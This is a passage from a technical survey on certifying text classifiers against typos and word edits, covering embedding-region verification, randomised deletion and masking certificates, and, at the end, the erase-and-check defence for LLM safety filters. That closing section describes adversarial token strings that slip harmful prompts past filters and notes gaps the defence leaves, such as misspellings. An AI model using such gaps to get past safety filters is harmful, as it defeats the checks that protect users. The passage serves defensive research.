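We can check exactly whether replacing one word changes the prediction by running the model with every word in the vocabulary in its place. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest word that changes the prediction. The ball adds no information about these replacements, since the other vectors it covers belong to no word. It becomes useful when several words can change at once and there are too many combinations to try.

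The certified ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word. For a three-layer transformer on Yelp, the average certified radius was 0.072, about a fifteenth of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Harmless words may be closer, but we can't tell from the radius alone whether any lie inside the ball.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions of vectors and real sentences the *embedding gap*. They note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They measure the gap by generating altered versions of a sentence and counting how many fall inside the verified regions. Smaller balls were easier to verify than larger ones but contained fewer of these sentences.

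They got better results on both measures by building the regions from altered sentences. They changed a sentence's characters or words, or rephrased it, then enclosed the resulting vectors in a box and rotated the box to fit them more closely. Training the network on adversarial points inside these boxes also made it easier to verify than training it on points inside balls.

A region built this way can still contain sentences that need different labels. In one task, the classifier must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If both sentences fall into the same verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

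Casadio and colleagues also verify only part of the classifier. A pretrained transformer turns each sentence into a single vector, and their proofs cover only the small network, with about 10,000 parameters, that classifies this vector. The box contains the vectors of the altered sentences they generated, but it is not guaranteed to contain the vector of a sentence with a different typo.

### A ball near the end of the network

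*WARP* certifies an even later part of BERT. The method corrects a model's mistakes on chosen texts by changing the last dense layer before the classifier, then certifies a ball around the vector that enters this layer. For the repaired SST-2 examples, the ball's average radius was 0.020 in BERT and 0.222 in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

These radii are conservative. When the vectors were changed at random, predictions first flipped at 25 to 400 times the certified distance. But random changes can miss the most harmful direction, so the true safe distance may be smaller than this range suggests.

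More basically, the certificate is hard to use on text. To find out whether a typo keeps the vector inside the ball, we have to run all of BERT's attention layers on the altered text. Running the final two layers as well takes almost no extra computation and gives us the prediction, so we learn nothing more from the certificate. It would save work only if we could prove that every permitted edit keeps the vector inside the ball, and that requires bounds for all the attention layers.

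### Why typos fall outside

The typo in "e2lection" replaces one token with six. A ball around the embedding of "election" contains only single vectors, so no radius covers this change. The extra tokens also shift the rest of the sentence by five positions.

A typo that leaves the number of tokens unchanged isn't necessarily covered either, because tokens with similar spellings don't always have similar embeddings. The vectors for "not" and "now" may be as far apart as those for two unrelated words.

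One reply is to list every typo of a word and build a region that contains all the results, as the synonym certificates do. With 26 letters, "election" has at most 459 variants at one edit. For a single edit to the text, though, we can instead run the model on each variant, which is exact and takes much less compute per text than bound propagation.

With two edits, certifying regions becomes more attractive than checking every misspelled text separately. If all 20 words of a text are as long as "election", there are about 40 million ways to put one typo in each of two words. But all sequences in a region must have the same length, and a misspelled "election" can have from one to nine tokens. Each of the 190 pairs of words therefore has up to 81 combinations of lengths, for a total of up to 15,390 regions. At 21 seconds per check, as in the three-layer tests of Huang, Wei and colleagues, one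 text could take almost four days. The number of regions also leaves out edits to spaces, which join or split words.

The size of the regions is probably a worse problem, because each one has to contain many unrelated embeddings. If their entries behaved like independent, normally distributed numbers, a box around 459 embeddings would extend about three standard deviations in each direction, and its corners would be about three times as far from the origin as a typical embedding. The methods above already struggle with balls much smaller than the distance between words, so they probably couldn't verify such a box in a model that hadn't been trained for it.

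A character-level transformer avoids some of this because one region can cover every substitution at a given position. Insertions still need a separate region for each possible insertion point, because each insertion shifts the characters after it.

Bound propagation can still work for some transformers when edits change the length of a text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) introduces ARC-Tran, a method for transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. It treats a one-layer model of this kind as a recurrent network, which reads a text step by step, and tracks positions so that they aren't mismatched in edited texts. The paper reports high certified accuracy for models trained with ARC-Tran, against edits that can change the text's length. The equivalence in the title doesn't apply to BERT, whose attention runs in both directions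 through twelve layers.

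## Certificates from random deletion and masking

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the class with the most votes. The proof that certifies this prediction depends only on how much an edit to the text can change the distribution of copies, not on the network's internals, so it holds for any program that takes a string and returns a class.

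This approach avoids all three obstacles to certifying transformers. The tokeniser is part of the program, and identical copies always produce identical tokens. The model can still read tokens, so it doesn't have to work on raw characters. The Lipschitz constant of attention doesn't matter because the proof assumes the worst possible answer on every copy that an edit affects. However, the certificate covers the vote across copies, not a single run of the model.

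### Hiding words

The earliest versions for text dealt with word substitutions. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms and certifies a text against an attacker who also substitutes synonyms. It doesn't cover typos such as "e2lection", because synonym lists don't include them.

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, hides a fixed share of the words behind a mask symbol. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $s$ of them, and an attacker has replaced $d$. The chance that a copy hides all $d$ replaced words is

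$$\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

Copies that hide every replaced word are the same for the original text and the altered one, so the classifier's votes can change only on the other copies. If a text has 100 words, of which 10 are visible in each copy and 5 are replaced, a random copy has a 58.4% chance of hiding all the replaced words. The attack can therefore shift each class's share of the votes by at most 41.6 percentage points. If the original shares were 95% and 5%, the leading class keeps at least 53.4% and the rival gets at most 46.6%, but six replacements could reverse the result.

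The replacement can be any string, so the certificate covers typos inside words. It doesn't cover inserting even one word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*, because that changes the number of positions in the text. Typing a space inside a word does the same.

Text-CRS covers inserted and deleted words, but it measures them by changes in embeddings and positions. Deleting the first of $n$ words moves the other $n-1$ words forward by one place and sends an empty slot to the end, for a total movement of $2(n-1)$. Even with a unanimous vote, Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most $n$. In a 20-word text, one deletion causes a total movement of 38, but Text-CRS can certify at most 20. Huang and colleagues conclude that the certified radius of Text-CRS is zero word insertions or deletions for any text longer than two words. They are comparing it with their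 own method, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Text-CRS may still be useful for small changes in word order, which it measures directly.

### Deleting words, characters or bytes

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete parts of the text instead of masking them. (This group, mostly at the University of Melbourne, is not the one that used interval bounds against typos.) The units can be words, characters or bytes. In the version for several classes, the procedure has three steps:

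1. Make 1,000 copies of the text, deleting each unit independently with probability $p$. The class with the most votes is the prediction.
2. Make another 4,000 copies and count their votes. From these, compute a cautious lower limit $\mu_1$ on the winner's true vote share and an upper limit $\mu_2$ on the runner-up's.
3. Calculate the certified radius from $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $p$.

The fresh copies in the second step matter because a class that wins partly by luck would otherwise have its share overestimated.

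The proof works because two similar texts often leave the same remainder after deletion. For example, "the film was good" and "the film was goood" differ only in the last word. If the units are words and the deletion rate is 0.9, that word disappears from 90% of the copies of either text. Those copies contain only some part of "the film was", and each possible remainder has the same probability for both texts. The two texts can therefore get different votes only in the other 10% of copies.

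With $r$ substituted words, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$. The winner's share can fall by at most $1-p^r$, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe as long as

$$\mu_1-\mu_2>2(1-p^r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and a deletion rate of 0.9, the formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.9=5.67$, so the radius is 5. Theorem 2 in *CERT-ED* gives the same formula, with $\frac12(2+\mu_2-\mu_1)$ in place of 0.55. We can check the radius directly. After five edits, the winner still has at least 54.0% of the votes and the rival at most 46.0%. After six, the limits are 48.1% and 51.9%, so the proof no longer guarantees that the winner stays ahead.

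Deletion noise also covers insertions. If someone changes "the film was good" to "the film was very good", 90% of the copies lose "very", and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original. In general, the proof uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest series of units that appears in both in the same order. It compares the copies in which everything outside that series has been deleted.

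Substitutions are the worst case. With the same vote shares, the vote is safe against any 5 substitutions, any 6 added words or any 21 removed words. *CERT-ED* swaps the figures for additions and removals in its table of radii because it treats the certified text as the one the attacker has already altered.

The margin argument also applies here. When words are deleted at a rate of 0.9, one word edit can change any vote share by at most 0.1, and therefore the margin by at most 0.2. The margin thus has a global Lipschitz constant of 0.2 in word edits, whichever classifier is used. Dividing the margin of 0.9 by 0.2 and rounding down gives a radius of 4. The exact formula gives 5 because it counts a copy affected by several edits only once.

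The original RS-Del certificate used only the winning class's share of the votes and required it to stay above one half. *CERT-ED* also uses the runner-up's share, which helps when there are many classes. If the winner has 65% of the votes and the strongest of several rivals has 10%, the radius at a deletion rate of 0.9 rises from 1 to 3.

### How much text has to go

Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius $r$ only if $p^r$ is greater than one half, where $p$ is the deletion rate, so the method must delete more than half of the units to certify one edit. The largest possible radius is 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%.

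Classifiers can remain accurate under heavy deletion when inputs are long and contain many redundant clues. RS-Del was first applied to MalConv, a convolutional network that detects malware from the bytes of a program. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, it classified 96.5% of one test set correctly, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 byte edits, out of a possible 138 at that deletion rate, so the votes on at least half of the files were nearly unanimous. Verified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. On a second set of files, accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, so the loss depends heavily on the data.

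Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on randomly shortened inputs, because a classifier trained in the ordinary way generally does badly on them. The proof uses only the model's outputs, but getting useful radii usually means retraining the model.

### Results on a transformer

*CERT-ED* applies the method to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer with the same basic design as BERT. It splits the text at spaces, deletes words at random, and passes the shortened text to RoBERTa's tokeniser. The radius is therefore measured in words, regardless of how many tokens each contains.

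Huang and colleagues tested on five datasets: AG-News, IMDB, SpamAssassin (emails, including spam), and LUN and SatNews (both for detecting unreliable or satirical news). The table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered text, followed by the median certified radius in words.

| Dataset | Average words | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
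| AG-News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 95.6 / 2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 | 85.8 / 16 |

RoBERTa can classify news items by topic from only a few words. When 90% of the words are removed, an average AG-News text has about four left, and the vote is still right 91.7% of the time. When 99% are removed, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word text are empty, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four classes.

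Deletion harms the classification of film reviews more than that of spam or news, even though the reviews are long. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not". At a deletion rate of 90%, that word is missing from nine copies in ten on average.

The word radius also gives a certificate for typos. A one-character edit causes at most one word edit, or two if it adds or removes a space, so a radius of 2 covers any such edit. On AG-News at a deletion rate of 80%, at least half of the test texts have a radius of 2 or more. The smoothed RoBERTa misclassifies 6.7% of all texts, so at least 43% are both correctly classified and certified against any one-character edit. The corresponding figure for the best LipsLev network on AG-News is 38.8%, and that network classifies 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly, compared with 93.3% for the smoothed RoBERTa.

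The two verified accuracies aren't strictly comparable. LipsLev's figure comes from the first 1,000 test texts and has no statistical uncertainty, while each smoothed certificate holds with 95% confidence. But 43% is a minimum derived from the median, so the true share may be higher. A transformer with an ordinary subword tokeniser can therefore have a useful certificate against typos, although Huang and colleagues report their radii only in words.

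The character radii are larger for longer texts. The median radius of 10 words for SpamAssassin covers five character edits of any kind, or ten if the attacker can't add or remove spaces.

Deletion gave better accuracy and certified larger sets of texts than RanMASK on four of the five datasets. The exception was AG-News, where RanMASK had 92.4% accuracy and a median radius of 4 substitutions with 90% of the words masked. Masks show where the missing words were, which probably helps when only a few words remain, but in long texts they may make classification harder. On IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50% with 95% of the words masked.

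Smoothing also helped against actual attacks, but by less than one might expect from the certificates. DeepWordBug, which alters characters inside words, reduced accuracy on AG-News to 43.5% for the ordinary RoBERTa, 47.7% with RanMASK and 56.9% with deletion. Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure, so a slow defence can look stronger than it is. The Clare attack made an average of 8,891 queries against the deletion model and 4,253 against RanMASK, and it did more damage to the deletion model.

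### Characters, words or tokens

Deleting characters would certify robustness to typos directly. Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that their method allows this, but they delete words in all their experiments.

The headline about the Spanish elections illustrates the difficulty. If we delete 80% of its 11 words, two remain, perhaps "Spain: president", and a reader could still guess that this is world news. If we delete 80% of its 76 characters, we might get "etn a:szo hxidy", which doesn't reveal the topic.

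However, the character version can delete a smaller share. The table gives the deletion rate each choice needs to certify one character edit, even if all the copies agree. The last row assumes that one character edit can cause 11 token edits, the limit for a typo in " elections" with GPT-2's tokeniser.

| Unit deleted | Largest effect of one character edit | Deletion rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 character | above 50% |
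| Words | 2 words | above 71% |
| Tokens | 11 tokens | above 94% |

Deleting tokens is therefore a poor choice against typos. The choice between deleting characters and deleting words depends on whether a model can classify a text better from just under half of its letters or from 29% of its words. RoBERTa classifies AG-News texts well from about that share of words, with an accuracy of 94.6% at a deletion rate of 70%.

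Subword tokenisers handle random letters badly because they break them into short, unfamiliar tokens. A transformer that takes bytes as input would do better, at least after training on shortened text. The malware detector learned from inputs with nearly all their bytes missing, but program files are far longer than headlines, so the same approach may not work on headlines.

### Deletion on LipsLev's own networks

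Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested character deletion, but on the convolutional networks they had trained for LipsLev. They deleted characters at a rate of 90% and used the same numbers of copies as above. The table shows their results for the networks that use the Euclidean norm ($p=2$ in LipsLev's notation), as percentages of the test texts. Edits are to characters.

| Dataset | Clean: LipsLev | Clean: deletion | One edit: LipsLev | One edit: deletion | Two edits: LipsLev | Two edits: deletion |
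|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 48.20 | 38.80 | 4.60 | 13.93 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 59.17 | 14.57 | 22.40 | 0.73 | 4.86 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 75.33 | 87.33 | 62.67 | 71.33 | 57.33 |
| IMDB | 60.60 | 48.36 | 8.67 | 33.67 | 0.87 | 18.43 |

LipsLev verified more texts than random deletion on AG-News and Fake-News, but fewer on SST-2 and IMDB. The IMDB result is unreliable because the standard deviation across training runs was 27 percentage points at one edit.

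The smoothed network's win on SST-2 is unimpressive because its accuracy, 59.17%, is only slightly higher than that of a classifier that gives every sentence the same label. Such a classifier is perfectly robust and would be right on 55.7% of the validation sentences used by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The smoothed network may have earned some of its certificates because its output barely depends on the text.

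This comparison puts deletion at a disadvantage in several ways. The networks were trained only on complete texts, under a Lipschitz constraint that suits LipsLev. At a deletion rate of 90%, a typical SST-2 sentence keeps about 10 characters and an AG-News text about 24. This rate allows radii of up to 6, but the experiment involved only one or two edits. A rate of 75% would have been enough for two edits and left two and a half times as much text.

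The table therefore gives little evidence of how character deletion would perform with a suitable model, but it does show that one can't add deletion to an existing classifier and expect good results. LipsLev was also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per AG-News text compared with 1.7 seconds for deletion.

### Adjusting the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate is a compromise. It may leave almost nothing of a short email and more than necessary of a long one. *AdaptDel* instead raises the rate with the number of tokens $n$:

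$$p(n)=\max\left(p_{\min},\,1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Above a certain length, this keeps about $k$ tokens on average. With $p_{\min}=0.9$ and $k=20$, the deletion rate is 0.9 for a text of 200 tokens and 0.98 for a text of 1,000. Both keep about 20 tokens, but the largest possible radius rises from 6 to 34.

The proof becomes harder because an insertion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. If five tokens are added to the text of 1,000, the rate rises from 0.98 to 0.9801, so even a remainder that both texts can produce has a slightly different probability for each. The difference depends on how many tokens remain. The new proof assumes that the winner's votes came from the remainders whose probability falls most. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given radius.

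*AdaptDel* tests this with RoBERTa on Yelp, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN. It reports a mean certified radius that is on average more than 50% larger than with *CERT-ED* and RanMASK, and clean accuracy at most 2 points lower. These figures include a variant called AdaptDel+, which searches for the best number of tokens to keep in each range of lengths. The gains were largest for long texts.

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. This corresponds to only four or five more edits at the rate in the SpamAssassin results above, where each additional edit adds about six or seven orders of magnitude. The number grows this quickly because each edit multiplies the number of possible texts by the vocabulary size and by the number of places for the edit.

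### Filling the gaps with synonyms

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, tries to make smoothing work for large language models without feeding them damaged text. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The method then hides some of these words and replaces them with similar ones, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. Its radius is measured in substituted tokens in the reduced text.

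Replacing words with synonyms instead of masking them makes the copies easier to read but weakens the proof. RanMASK's argument works because masking removes all information about a word, so the original and altered texts produce the same copy when the altered word is masked. A synonym keeps some of that information. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "bad", and a classifier uses only that word. The copies of the original contain "good" or "great", and those of the altered text contain "bad" or "awful". Every vote changes, although the formula would limit the shift to 10% when a tenth of the words are not replaced. The bound holds only if the replacement doesn't depend on the hidden word, for example if a model predicts it from the visible context alone.

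*CluCERT* also multiplies the permitted shift by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 gives larger radii, but using one requires a proof that it holds for every altered text. The grouping step needs the same kind of proof, since an edit may change which group is largest. The radius also applies to the reduced text, so an edit to the original could fall outside it by changing which words the language model keeps. These certificates need more support before one can rely on them as guarantees for the text a user types.

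### Objections to certifying by vote

The most obvious drawback is the number of model calls. A certificate that uses 1,000 votes for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius needs 5,000 runs. This is manageable for RoBERTa because the copies are short and a GPU can process many at once. In *CERT-ED*, a certificate took 2.4 seconds for an average AG-News text and 5.8 seconds for an average SatNews text on one A100. RanMASK took 4.0 and 17.8 seconds because masks don't shorten the text. Bound propagation needed 21 to 100 seconds per check on transformers with at most three layers.

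With a large language model, 5,000 runs per text would often take too much computation. An operator can skip the certificate and only take the vote, but even that multiplies the computation for every text. Using fewer copies reduces the radius. In the earlier example, statistical uncertainty lowers the radius from 5 to 4 if 95 of 100 copies vote for the winner, but leaves it at 5 if 3,800 of 4,000 do.

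A certificate based on a sample can also be wrong. At 95% confidence, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of giving too large a radius, so among 1,000 texts there could be about 50 such errors. A higher confidence level makes these errors rarer and need not reduce the radius. In the example with 3,800 votes out of 4,000, the radius is still 5 at 99.9% confidence.

The prediction itself is also random. The proof compares the exact vote shares, which nobody can compute for a text of ordinary length. If an attacker makes five edits and the winner's true share falls to the limit of 54.0%, a new vote with 1,000 copies will pick the wrong class about once in 200 attempts, and a vote with more copies will do so less often. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly may eventually succeed, even though the certificate is correct.

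The certificate also does not cover a single run of RoBERTa on the full text, whose answer may still change after a typo. This matters only if someone uses the model without the vote. LipsLev similarly certifies networks built for the purpose rather than existing ones.

Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable, because a certificate can cover texts that need different labels. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". Word-level certificates are therefore better suited to topics, spam and unreliable news, where the evidence is spread over the text, than to short statements of opinion.

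### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) uses deletion without randomness. Its procedure, *erase-and-check*, protects a filter that labels prompts to a language model as harmful or safe. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful prompt past such a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens.

Erase-and-check deletes up to $d$ tokens from the prompt in every permitted way and runs the filter on the full prompt and on each result. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful prompt and an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to it, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and restores the original, so the procedure rejects the attacked prompt too. The proof uses no vote shares and assumes only that the filter is deterministic.

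The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens:

| Permitted attack | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens in any positions | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens in any positions | more than $10^{20}$ |

The method is practical for added endings and perhaps for single blocks, but not for many scattered tokens.

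It also gives a guarantee only for harmful prompts. Each additional check is another chance for the filter to reject a safe prompt by mistake. Deleting words can even turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one, for example by removing "don't" from a warning.

Typos inside the harmful prompt are not covered either. Deleting tokens can remove a misspelled word but can't restore the original, and the filter may not recognise what is left as harmful. Random deletion handles this case because its classifier takes a majority vote over copies of the text, most of which lack the misspelled word.
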